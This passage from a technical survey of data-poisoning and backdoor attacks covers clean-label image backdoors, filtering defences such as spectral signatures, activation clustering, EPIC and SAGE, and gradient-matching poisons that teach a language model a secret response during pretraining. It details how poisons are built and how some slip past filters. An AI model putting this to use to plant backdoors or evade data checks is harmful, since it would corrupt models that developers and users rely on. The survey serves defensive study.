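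Narcissus computes its trigger without simulating the victim's training, so it does not approximate the bilevel problem as Sleeper Agent does and is closer to the methods for fooling a finished network. The idea is that a pattern that already resembles the evidence for "bird" needs only a few examples to become a reliable trigger, whereas an arbitrary patch needs many. The attacker also needs less information, because the surrogate can be trained without pictures from the victim's other classes. It first trains on public images that suit the victim's task but come from different classes, such as photographs of other people if the victim is building a face recogniser, and then trains briefly on pictures of the attacker's chosen class. The poisons do contain the trigger, however faintly, so Narcissus does not plant a hidden-trigger backdoor.

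Zeng and colleagues tested all-to-one attacks. With 25 poisons, Narcissus succeeded on 97.36% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. With 50 poisons, it reached 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With three, it reached 99.89% on a set of about 12,000 celebrity photographs. The poisons seem to be necessary, since Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of only 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 network. This comparison is needed because a pattern that looks like a bird to one network might fool another without any poisoning.

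In the same tests, Sleeper Agent reached 6% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The tests used very few poisons for this method, which reached only about 25% even with 50 poisons in the original CIFAR-10 experiments.

These tests also included BadNets poisons, which the comparison by Souri and colleagues had left out. With the same number of poisons (25), a fixed patch succeeded on 88.12% of CIFAR-10 images when the poisons were mislabeled and 2.60% when their labels were correct. An attacker who can change labels therefore has no reason to use Sleeper Agent with 25 poisons, because a hand-made patch works far better. Optimising the poisons mainly helps an attacker who needs correct labels and no visible patch. Optimising the trigger can also make the attack stronger. On Tiny-ImageNet, the mislabeled patch succeeded on only 0.39% of images, far below Narcissus, which optimises its trigger.

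Other attacks combine the two approaches or change which part of the data the attacker controls. *Silent Killer* (2023) first optimises a trigger on a surrogate network and then uses gradient matching to compute the poisons. In its experiments, matching can raise success substantially compared with an attack that omits it. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) designs the trigger together with the choice of images to poison. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the attacker changes only the training labels, and a generator produces the triggered images at test time. This reverses the clean-label constraint and suits an attacker who works as an annotator.

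### Retests in 2026

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, retested nine clean-label attacks alongside a new one of their own. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker had 20 poisons and ε = 10. In another, the attacker had 500 poisons, and each earlier attack used its published settings. The results for five of the earlier attacks and the new one were:

| Attack | Trigger | 20 poisons | 500 poisons |
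|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Arbitrary patch | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| Sleeper Agent | Arbitrary patch | 0.70% | 61.3% |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| COMBAT | Pattern from a trained generator | 6.08% | 92.18% |
| SIG | Fixed wave pattern | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Checkerboard | Pattern derived from a formula | 95.72% | 100% |

Sleeper Agent's 61.3% is 24 points below its original average, but it does not contradict the earlier result. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on one class pair, cars to planes, and a gap of that size is within the normal variation between pairs.

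The Narcissus results are harder to reconcile with the original ones. In the 20-poison test, the trigger was no stronger at test time than in training, and making it 1.5 times as strong raised success only to 0.97%. Zeng and colleagues had used triple strength and a looser bound, which may explain much of the difference. But Narcissus then reached only half its original success rate with 500 poisons, twenty times as many as Zeng and colleagues had needed. The two studies also targeted different classes, planes and birds, which may matter. Until someone repeats both tests with the same class and trigger strength, the 97% figure for 25 poisons is best treated as what the attack can do in favourable conditions.

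Trigger strength at test time complicates many of these comparisons. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), which uses both Sleeper Agent and Narcissus as baselines, doubles the trigger's strength at test time and describes this as common practice. This can produce a far higher success rate than testing with the trigger as it appeared in training.

### A strong trigger without numerical optimisation

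The checkerboard pattern makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker across the whole image. Yang, Huang and colleagues derived it by asking which pattern stands out most from the normal variation in photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. If gᵢ is the change to pixel i, between −1 and 1, the pattern should therefore maximise

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,

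where the first sum covers all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours and λ and β are positive constants. The largest possible value of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² is 4, when one pixel has +1 and its neighbour −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are. The attacker multiplies it by 10 or so, adds it to some pictures of the chosen class and keeps their labels.

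With 20 poisons, this worked on 95.72% of triggered CIFAR-10 images from all the other classes, and with one poison it worked on 74.41%. The same trigger fooled clean networks at most 5.20% of the time. Random noise with the same bound reached only 0.64%, so the pattern matters a great deal. Yang, Huang and colleagues also computed a pattern numerically from the statistics of all 50,000 training images. It looked much like a checkerboard and reached 93.48%, so the extra computation didn't help the attacker here.

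The attack worked less well in harder settings. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it needed 520 poisons (40% of the chosen class) and a bound of 16 to reach a success rate of 83.76%. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 learned the backdoor 36% of the time from 20 poisons and 54% from 100.

Making the checkerboard poisons took less than a tenth of a second, while most of the optimised attacks took between about 1,000 and 100,000 seconds. Correctly labeled backdoor poisons therefore do not require gradients, although the failure of simple patches had suggested that they did. However, the attacker must add the pattern to the training images and later alter pixels across the whole of each test image. None of the fixed patterns in these tests allows a trigger like Sleeper Agent's, which is a small patch that the attacker chooses and the victim never sees before the attack.

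## Tests of filters and other defences on image data

In most of these backdoor experiments, the victim trained on every image in the dataset, including the poisons. A more careful developer would try to filter out the poisons first. This works very well against BadNets and similar attacks, because the trigger that makes the poisons effective also makes them easy to find. Filters are less effective against optimised poisons, but some still prevent many attacks.

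### Why fixed-trigger poisons stand out

Suppose an attacker pastes a yellow square on 250 pictures of dogs, labels them "cat" and adds them to the training set. As with BadNets, the network learns to rely on the square. In its features, the mislabeled dogs end up far from the real cats, although both groups have the same label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) likewise explains that the shared trigger creates a dominant direction in the features and that the poisons are outliers along it.

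Poisons from Sleeper Agent and Witches' Brew have correct labels and no shared pattern that a person would notice. A filter can find them only if the optimisation left some other trace in the features or gradients.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the separation between poisons and clean images into a filter. The defender takes these steps:

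1. Train a network on all the data, poisons included.
2. For each class, run the images with that label through the network and record their features at a late layer.
3. Calculate the average m of these features and the direction v in which they vary most.
4. Give every image x the score ((f(x) − m) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and train a new network on the rest.

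For example, suppose a class has 95 clean images at 0 along the main direction and five poisons at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poison 90.25. A defender who expects at most five poisons removes the seven highest-scoring images, including all five poisons. Now suppose the clean images are spread between −2 and 2, with an average of 0, and the poisons are at 1. The overall average is 0.05 and each poison scores about 0.9, while a clean image at 2 scores 3.8. There is no gap between the scores, and the filter removes clean images first.

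Distant poisons also help determine which direction the filter examines. If poisons make up a share q of the class and lie at an average distance d from the clean images, they add q(1 − q)d² to the variance along the line between the two groups. With q = 0.05, a distance of 10 adds 4.75 and a distance of 1 adds only 0.0475. If the clean features have a variance of about 1 in every direction, distant poisons largely determine the direction of greatest variance. Nearby poisons hardly affect it, so it may instead reflect differences in pose or background.

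Tran and colleagues proved that the filter separates the groups reliably if

d² ≥ 6σ²/q,

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, d must be at least about 11σ. With 10%, 7.7σ is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but smaller groups of poisons do need to lie farther away.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using single pixels or small shapes as triggers. When they added 500, the filter missed at most seven in any of the eight main runs. The retrained networks gave triggered images the attacker's label about as often as a network trained on clean data did, and their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The filter also removed every poisoned image from a mixed class of cats and dogs labeled "pets", so natural variety within a class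 did not hide them.

The filter did worst in a run with 250 poisons, where the network had only partly learned the backdoor, with a success rate of 74%. It left 57 of the poisons in the data, too few to plant the backdoor again. The method did not work on raw pixels, because the trigger stands out only after the network has learned to respond to it.

The defender does not know which class contains the poisons, so the filter removes images from every class. To protect against 250 poisons, it removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. CIFAR-10 has enough images to lose this many, but a small dataset might not.

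### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used the same separation without needing to estimate the number of poisons. The defender again trains a network on all the data and records the outputs of its last hidden layer for every training image. For each class, the defender compresses these outputs to about ten numbers per image and splits the images into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

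K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them contains poisons. Their relative sizes are a clue, because in the tests a poisoned class usually split into one group with nearly all the poisons and another with nearly all the clean images, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The defender can also calculate how well two groups fit the data compared with one. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. The group is probably clean if the results match its labels, but if the network classifies images labelled as speed limits as stop signs, for example, somebody has probably changed the labels.

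The method was almost perfect against fixed triggers with wrong labels. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen, Carvalho and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on a set of traffic signs.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues attributed this to the poisons' resemblance to their original class, which the network must learn to tell apart from the attacker's class. To avoid detection, an attacker would need poisons that resemble the attacker's class inside whatever network the victim trains. The researchers saw no obvious way to do this and still have a convenient trigger such as a sticky note. Hidden-trigger attacks come close, because their poisons are correctly labelled pictures of the attacker's class. Correct labels also weaken the check by retraining, because a network trained without the poisons would probably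 still give them the same label, and the defender would conclude that the group was clean.

### Filtering gradient-matching poisons

Geiping and colleagues tested filtering against Witches' Brew poisons made with a 4% budget and ε = 16. They measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of its class and found that the distances were distributed much the same for poisons and clean images. An outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisons on average, where random deletion would have caught 200. When the filter removed 1,000 images, it caught 467 poisons, where random deletion would have caught 400.

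These figures are often a fair summary of how hard the poisons are to find, but the test was unusually difficult. A 4% budget means 2,000 poisons, all in one class of 5,000 images. Outlier filters can hardly work when 40% of a class is poisoned, because the poisons then help define what is normal.

Yang and colleagues tested filters at the more usual budget of 1%, with ε = 8, on 100 poisoned datasets. After 200 epochs of training, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, 10% with spectral signatures and 11% with activation clustering. Accuracy fell from 95.0% without a defence to 93.0% with spectral signatures and 90.9% with activation clustering. Each filter, although designed for fixed triggers, therefore prevented about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In a training run of 40 epochs, however, spectral signatures lowered the success rate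 only from 25% to 17%.

Some poisons may be detectable because the attack works only if they behave unusually. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of the most effective poisons move towards the target's gradient during training. The features of these poisons may also move away from those of their own class, even if most other poisons look normal.

### Defences against Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues tested their backdoor against a wide range of defences in their main CIFAR-10 set-up. To test the two filters, they trained a network on the poisoned data, removed the suspicious images and trained a second network from scratch.

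| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Private training | 13.14% | 70.00% |
| Mixup augmentation | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Neuron pruning (second-mildest setting) | 27.87% | 71.75% |
| Unlearning for 20 epochs | 59.51% | 64.55% |
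| STRIP | 62.68% | 92.23% |

Both filters reduced the attack's success, but neither stopped it. Souri and colleagues concluded that the defences either fail to neutralise the attack reliably or reduce accuracy too much. That conclusion fits activation clustering, which lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, but it seems too harsh on spectral signatures, which prevented more than half of the misclassifications while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. The standard error of the 37.17% figure is about 10 points, so results probably varied widely between runs, and a developer could not count on that reduction in a particular case.

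Activation clustering lowered accuracy much less in other tests, by four points in the 200-epoch test by Yang and colleagues and by eight in their 40-epoch test. Part of the loss may depend on how the defender treats clean classes. A version that always discards the smaller group would remove at least 30% of a clean class that split 70 to 30 or more evenly.

The other entries in the table work differently. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, so that the network learns to ignore small changes. Pruning disables neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. With a mild setting, the backdoor still worked 51.03% of the time, and accuracy was 80.05%. With the strongest setting, the backdoor worked only 3.35% of the time, but accuracy was just 16.56%, close to guessing. Unlearning tries to identify poisons early in training and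 reverse their effect.

STRIP checks the images that the finished model receives, not the training data. The defender blends other pictures into each input and rejects the input if the prediction stays the same in every blend, since a trigger may be causing that prediction. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would make the model put images of every class into one class. It did not flag the backdoored class in any run, possibly because Sleeper Agent's trigger only has to work on one source class.

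### Private training and augmentation

Defenders can also weaken poisons without finding them, by using differentially private stochastic gradient descent (private training). This method was designed to stop a model from revealing details of individual training examples. At each step, the defender clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, as Hong and colleagues did, and adds random noise to the total. If the maximum is 1, a poison with a gradient of length 5 has only a fifth of its normal effect, and the noise obscures what remains.

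The method limits the influence of every example, including unusual clean images that the network needs in order to learn, which explains the 70% accuracy in the test against Sleeper Agent. Against gradient matching, Yang and colleagues used private training to reduce the success rate to 2%, but accuracy was 80.7%, about 14 points below that of the undefended network. Geiping and colleagues found that lowering their attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. They had clipped the gradient of each whole batch instead of each example, so their experiment mainly measured the effect of the noise.

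An attacker who expects private training can make the attack more resistant to it. Geiping and colleagues did this simply by applying the same clipping and noise to the poisons' gradients while computing the poisons. The formal guarantees of private training still apply in principle, as do those of partition voting, but the noise needed for a useful guarantee usually ruins the model's accuracy.

Augmentation lowers accuracy far less. Random crops and flips reduced Witches' Brew's success until the attacker allowed for them. Mixup is a stronger form of augmentation that trains the network on blends of two pictures and blends their labels to match, such as 70% cat and 30% truck. This disturbs the faint pattern on which gradient matching depends. Against Sleeper Agent, mixup lowered accuracy by only one point, but it lowered the attack's success rate by only about 16 points. Souri and colleagues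 had computed these poisons to survive crops and flips. An attacker who also allowed for mixup might recover some of the lost success, as happened with the simpler augmentations.

### Hand-made poisons that blend in

The evidence does not support a rule that filters catch hand-made poisons and miss optimised ones. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed fixed-trigger attacks to avoid a clear separation between poisoned and clean images in the network's feature space. They put the trigger on two sets of training images, one with the attacker's label and another with correct labels. The correctly labelled images keep the network from relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with other features. They also used weaker or more varied triggers in training than at test time, which spreads the poisons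 out in feature space. Filters that depend on a clear separation, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, performed poorly against these attacks.

Images poisoned with a simple trigger can be hard to separate from clean ones if the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, which leaves the features of poisoned and clean images close together. However, spectral signatures removed most single-pixel poisons in the original experiments, so a subtle trigger may defeat one filter but not another.

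The clearest comparison is by Han and colleagues, who tested the same filters on optimised and hand-made triggers. One attack, Narcissus, optimises a faint pattern. The other three came from Wicked Oddities, a method that uses a hand-made trigger but carefully selects the pictures that will carry it. All four attacks used correct labels and poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
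|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | Fixed patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | Fixed image blended in | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | Fixed wave | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first rescaling the features, so that ordinary variation does not hide the poisons. Both filters worked well against the optimised trigger, though they lowered accuracy by about five points. Activation clustering did almost nothing against the three fixed triggers. Poisons with an optimised trigger still share a pattern, and they can form a group if that pattern strongly affects the network. How a trigger is made therefore does not determine how easy the poisons are to find.

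### Whether a general filter is possible

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can identify backdoors in general without assumptions about the data. Suppose most training photographs of a certain fish show an angler holding it. A network might learn that fingers indicate the fish, and adding fingers to another picture could then change the network's prediction. An attacker could have produced exactly the same dataset on purpose, so examining it cannot reveal whether the fingers are a natural feature or a trigger.

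Every filter must therefore assume something about how poisons differ from natural variation. Spectral signatures require a large distance between poisoned and clean examples, and activation clustering requires the class to divide into two distinct groups. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derive a filter that provably works when this is true. This assumption suits a conspicuous patch but seems a poor fit for Sleeper Agent, whose trigger does not appear in the training data.

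*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives their argument some experimental support. It examines patterns that act like triggers in networks nobody has poisoned. Activation clustering gave overlapping scores to sets of images with and without these patterns, and many completely clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with the patterns.

Filters can still be useful despite this argument, because a developer may know a good deal about what the data should look like or have a few trustworthy examples. Attackers also leave traces when they use a known method, and several filters are designed to detect features peculiar to optimised poisons.

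### Deep k-NN

Peri, Gupta and colleagues proposed Deep k-NN in 2019 to defend against feature collision and Convex Polytope, two attacks whose poisons have features close to those of another class. The defender finds each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. For example, if k is 5 and all five neighbours of a poisoned ship image are labelled "frog", the defender removes the ship image.

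The method needs no verified examples, but it relies on the other labels being mostly correct. It can also fail when there are many poisons. If six poisoned ships lie close together, each has five neighbours labeled "ship", and the defender keeps them all. A larger k makes this harder, but the attacker can add more poisons if the budget allows. Koh and colleagues had used clustering similarly to get past filters for linear classifiers.

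When De Gaspari and colleagues retrained only the last part of a pretrained network on 50 pictures per class, deep k-NN generally worked at small poison budgets but soon failed as the number of poisons grew. Gradient matching poses a further problem for deep k-NN because it does not aim to bring the poisons' features close to the target's. In the 40-epoch test by Yang and colleagues, deep k-NN lowered gradient matching's success rate only from 25% to 21%.

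### EPIC

Yang and colleagues designed EPIC after noticing that most gradient-matching poisons contribute little to the attack. When the victim trained from scratch, about 8% of the poisons (around 40 out of 500) were responsible for the attack's success. The attacker can bring only a few pictures' gradients close to the target's within the perturbation bound. These few poisons start from different pictures and follow different paths during training, so they become isolated from one another and from their own class.

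After an initial period of normal training, EPIC selects representative images for each class so that every image's gradient is close to that of some representative. It then removes any representative that represents only itself. For example, if six images have gradients of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 5, 5.1 and 9, and the defender may choose three representatives, the best choice is 1.1, either 5 or 5.1, and 9. The defender then drops the image at 9 because it represents no other image. EPIC repeats this every few epochs, because the gradients change and more of the effective poisons become isolated. To save time, it uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer.

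EPIC doesn't require a clean dataset or a pretrained network. With representatives making up 10% of the data, it reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3% over 200 epochs, with an accuracy of 92.5%. Larger shares gave slightly more protection but reduced accuracy further. EPIC also lowered Sleeper Agent's success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, a much larger reduction than spectral signatures had achieved in the original tests. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%.

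To evade this defence, an attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients are close enough together that none looks isolated. Yang and colleagues expect this to require too much computation or weaken the attack. They report that starting from similar images does not produce such groups, but leave open whether a better choice of images might. Their threat model allows the attacker to know the defence, but the poisons in their main tests came from attacks that were not designed to avoid it.

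EPIC can reduce accuracy when the dataset is small. De Gaspari and colleagues used it with the 500 pictures in their transfer-learning test, where it stopped every attack but lowered accuracy from about 89% to between 70% and 74% at its mildest setting. In the original transfer-learning tests, which used the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy did not fall.

De Gaspari and colleagues proposed an alternative for this setting. They describe each image by the average and variance of its features at many depths of the pretrained network, compare this description with the average for each class, and remove the image if the closest class differs from its label. They argue that a successful poison must resemble the target's class at some depth of the network, whatever method the attacker used. Of the gradient-matching attacks that would have succeeded without the filter, 3.95% still succeeded with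 it, on average over four networks, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the poisons it missed did not affect the model anyway.

This method needs a well-trained public network, but no verified images. It does not yet apply to networks trained from scratch, for which Witches' Brew was designed. An attacker who knows the chosen description could add it to the objective and try to keep the poisons close to their own class. The claim that this constraint would ruin the attack is plausible but untested, because the tests used ordinary poisons that were not adapted to the defence.

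### SAGE

In October 2026, Han and colleagues proposed SAGE, which starts from a few images that the defender already knows to be clean or poisoned. The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. Because 22 images are far too few to train a poison detector, SAGE trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar features to images of the same class. It then uses this network to measure the similarity s between each suspicious image and every verified one.

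The estimated probability that an image is a poison is a weighted average,

Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ),

where gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ sets how much the closest examples dominate. Suppose there were only one verified image of each kind and τ were 10. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to the poison and 0.5 to the clean image would get a score of about 0.98. SAGE removes everything with a score of at least 0.5.

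When gradient matching used 500 poisons, SAGE found more than 480 of them on average at every perturbation bound, and removed fewer than 900 images in total. The attack then succeeded in 0% to 5% of cases, down from 75% to 100% without a defence. Each figure comes from 20 attacks, so 5% means a single success, and the true rate could be several times higher. SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Narcissus still succeeded in 13% of cases, and the three Wicked attacks in 27% to 46%. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against Sleeper Agent.

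SAGE needs two confirmed poisons to work from, which is a serious limitation. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of correctly labeled poisons of this kind. If 1% of the images are poisons, a perfect inspector would need to check about 200 random images to find two, and an inspector who misses 86% would need to check about 1,400. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning up after an investigation has exposed part of an attack than to routinely screening new data. The clean examples also need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, the filter removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

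An attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two confirmed ones would be little help in identifying the others. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this would challenge the method's central assumption, and that keeping the verified images secret would not prevent it. More varied poisons might each be less effective, but nobody has measured the trade-off.

### Why the tests disagree

The same filter can appear effective in one study and ineffective in another. The table gives the success rate of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, followed by the model's accuracy on clean images.

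| Defence | Yang and colleagues: trained from scratch for 40 epochs, ε = 8 | De Gaspari and colleagues: pretrained network, ε = 10 to 30 | Han and colleagues: trained from scratch for 200 epochs, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% (92.5%) | 100% (89.5%) | 95% (94.9%) |
| Spectral signatures | 17% (90.1%) | 74% (64.7%) | not tested |
| Deep k-NN | 21% (91.9%) | 48% (87.6%) | 10% (90.1%) |
| EPIC | 3% (90.9%) | 0% (73.0%) | 5% (87.9%) |
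| De Gaspari's filter | not tested | 3% (89.4%) | not tested |
| SAGE | not tested | not tested | 5% (89.9%) |

De Gaspari and colleagues counted only attacks that succeed without a defence, so the first figure in their column is 100%. The accuracy beside it is for clean data. Their poison budget of 14% helps explain why spectral signatures did poorly. Fourteen per cent of 500 images is 70, and each class has only 50 clean images, so the poisons seem to have outnumbered the clean images they were supposed to stand out from.

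The results for deep k-NN in the last column are harder to explain. It removed only about 39 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. EPIC removed about 60 poisons along with 20,000 clean images, and the rate fell to 5%. Deleting that many images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. Perhaps both filters happened to catch the small group of poisons that matter, which Yang and colleagues had put at about 40.

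Deep k-NN removed only about 225 of 50,000 images, but accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, which suggests that the defended networks were also trained differently from the undefended one. If so, the difference in training may explain part of the fall in attack success. SAGE's detection of 480 poisons does not depend on how the victim trains, so it is stronger evidence for that filter than the success rate is. Training a network on the unfiltered data with the same settings as the defended ones would show how much protection the filters themselves provide.

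## Experiments with optimised text in language models

The attacks on image models all rely on changing pixels by small amounts. Text does not allow this, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can swap one token for another but can't use anything in between. Researchers have still found ways to compute poisoned text. One attack produced text so garbled that an ordinary quality filter caught every poison, while another got most of its poisons past five filters.

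### Two ways round discrete tokens

The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can calculate a gradient for those numbers, as for pixels, and it might indicate that the embedding of "cat" should move slightly in some direction. But the new point almost certainly isn't the embedding of any token, so no text would produce it. The attacker can't try every possible text either, because 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136 can form about 10¹²⁰¹ sequences.

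One solution is a continuous relaxation. At each position, the attacker replaces the token with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, such as 70% "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% spread over everything else. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The weights can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient methods work on them. At the end, the attacker turns each set of weights back into one token. This may lose some of the effect, because the optimisation worked on blends that no real text contains.

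The other solution, gradient-guided substitution, uses real tokens throughout. If a token has the embedding e and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss at that position, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ should change the loss by about

(e′ − e) · g.

Suppose the current token's embedding is e = (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is g = (2, −1). Replacing the token with one at (0, 1) should change the loss by −3, and with one at (1, 1) by −1, so the first looks better. A single gradient gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimates are rough because embeddings lie far apart, so the attacker computes the actual loss for the most promising candidates and keeps the best.

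*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attack that used substitution. According to *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025), the attack replaced the tokens of a trigger phrase in the poisons, so that the phrase disappeared from the training data but the trained model still responded to it. The method did not try to keep the sentences fluent or preserve each one's effect on training, so individual poisons were weak, and filters that look for unnatural text could find them.

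Fluency matters because text has no close counterpart to the perturbation bound ε. A picture looks the same after every pixel has changed by 8, but changing a few words can turn a sentence into nonsense. Defenders can look for such nonsense in two ways. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens, and scrambled text usually scores much higher. A quality classifier is a model trained to grade documents, and developers can use one to remove junk from web data whether or not they are worried about poisoning.

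### Teaching a model a secret response

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) applied gradient matching to the pretraining of language models, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. They intended it as a defence for publishers, who could poison a dataset before releasing it and later test whether somebody had trained a model on it. An attacker could use the same technique.

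The publisher chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. The poisons are meant to make a model give the response to the prompt, although the training data never contain the two together. The attack uses a continuous relaxation to adjust the poisons' tokens so that their combined training gradient matches that of the secret prompt and response, as Witches' Brew does with a mislabelled target's gradient.

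For each secret, Bouaziz and colleagues used a surrogate model trained on clean text to make 64 poisons of 256 tokens each. They scattered repeated copies through the training data and trained new models from different random starting parameters. The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the training sets had 5 or 10 billion tokens. Poisons usually made up 0.003% of the tokens, or 150,000 out of 5 billion.

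The success score was the share of the response's tokens that were among the model's 20 most likely predictions at the right point. This is a looser test than requiring the model to write the response, since a token in twentieth place counts as a success. Any one token would rank that high by chance about 0.04% of the time (20 out of 49,136). With five-token responses, the smallest model scored 20%, the middle one 80% and the largest 100%. Accuracy on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

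In the paper, the probability that an unpoisoned model would do as well as the largest poisoned one is below 10⁻⁵⁵. This measures how sure the publisher can be that the model trained on the poisons, not how firmly the model learned the response. A few tokens are enough to make the probability tiny. In one test on the 135-million-parameter model, with four secrets and one-token responses, three sets of poisons put one, two and three of the four tokens among the model's ten most likely predictions, giving probabilities of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

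The three sets came from surrogates of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest surrogate produced the best poisons for the small model. The attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues computed the poisons for one tokenizer, but when the victim used the Llama 3 tokenizer instead, an average of 59% of the response tokens over two training runs still reached the top 20. Further training on a billion tokens of clean text didn't change the scores.

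The amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found with hand-made poisons. Bouaziz and colleagues doubled the training set twice, halving the share of poison each time. The score was 25% with 5 billion tokens, 25% with 10 billion and 20% with 20 billion. They conclude that the attack needs at least around 120,000 poisoned tokens. But their percentages imply that every run contained 150,000, so the experiment shows that a fixed amount keeps working as the dataset grows, without establishing the minimum. The 25% score is far below the 80% that a model of the same size reached elsewhere with the same share of poison and the same length of response. This test used a single secret, and some secrets may be much harder to teach than others.

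#### What optimisation added

A simpler, hand-made poison places single tokens from the prompt and the response in otherwise random text, in the positions they would have in the secret. With the largest model and the same share of poison, it gave a p-value of only about 10⁻³, against 10⁻⁵⁵ for the optimised poisons, so using the gradient made a great difference. Another simple method, putting the whole secret in the training data, worked better than both the hand-made and the optimised poisons. Optimisation is therefore useful only to someone who has to keep the secret out of the text, for instance because the developer blocks the model from repeating its training data word for word. The comparison between mislabelled patches and Sleeper Agent led to much the same conclusion.

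The sample poisons that Bouaziz and colleagues print contain several runs of two or three tokens from the end of the secret sequence, where the response is, although they write that the secret shares no run of tokens with the poisons. The full response does not appear in these samples, but the model may have learned it partly by piecing together fragments.

The trigger is one exact prompt of 256 tokens, and no experiment placed it inside other text. The attack is therefore not a backdoor in the same sense as Sleeper Agent, and is closer to Witches' Brew in this respect.

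#### A quality classifier catches every poison

Bouaziz and colleagues ran a publicly available quality classifier from NVIDIA on the poisoned data, and it marked every poison as low quality. This is the clearest known case of a filter catching optimised poisons. A person would also have caught them, because the printed samples are mostly strings of unrelated words and word fragments.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) reported the same test result in the preprint of *Winter Soldier* and called the poisons easily filtered. In the later conference version, they wrote only that the poisons can be filtered, and added that they had not tried to make them stealthy.

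Neither version reports how many clean documents the classifier also marked as low quality. A developer who already discards such documents would lose nothing more by relying on it, but other developers can't tell how much clean text they would lose. The evidence that a perplexity filter would catch the poisons is much weaker. The poisons had an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2, and the paper gives no figures for clean text. Taken at face value, 8.6 is not high. Ordinary web text can score about the same, so a perplexity filter might well have missed these poisons.

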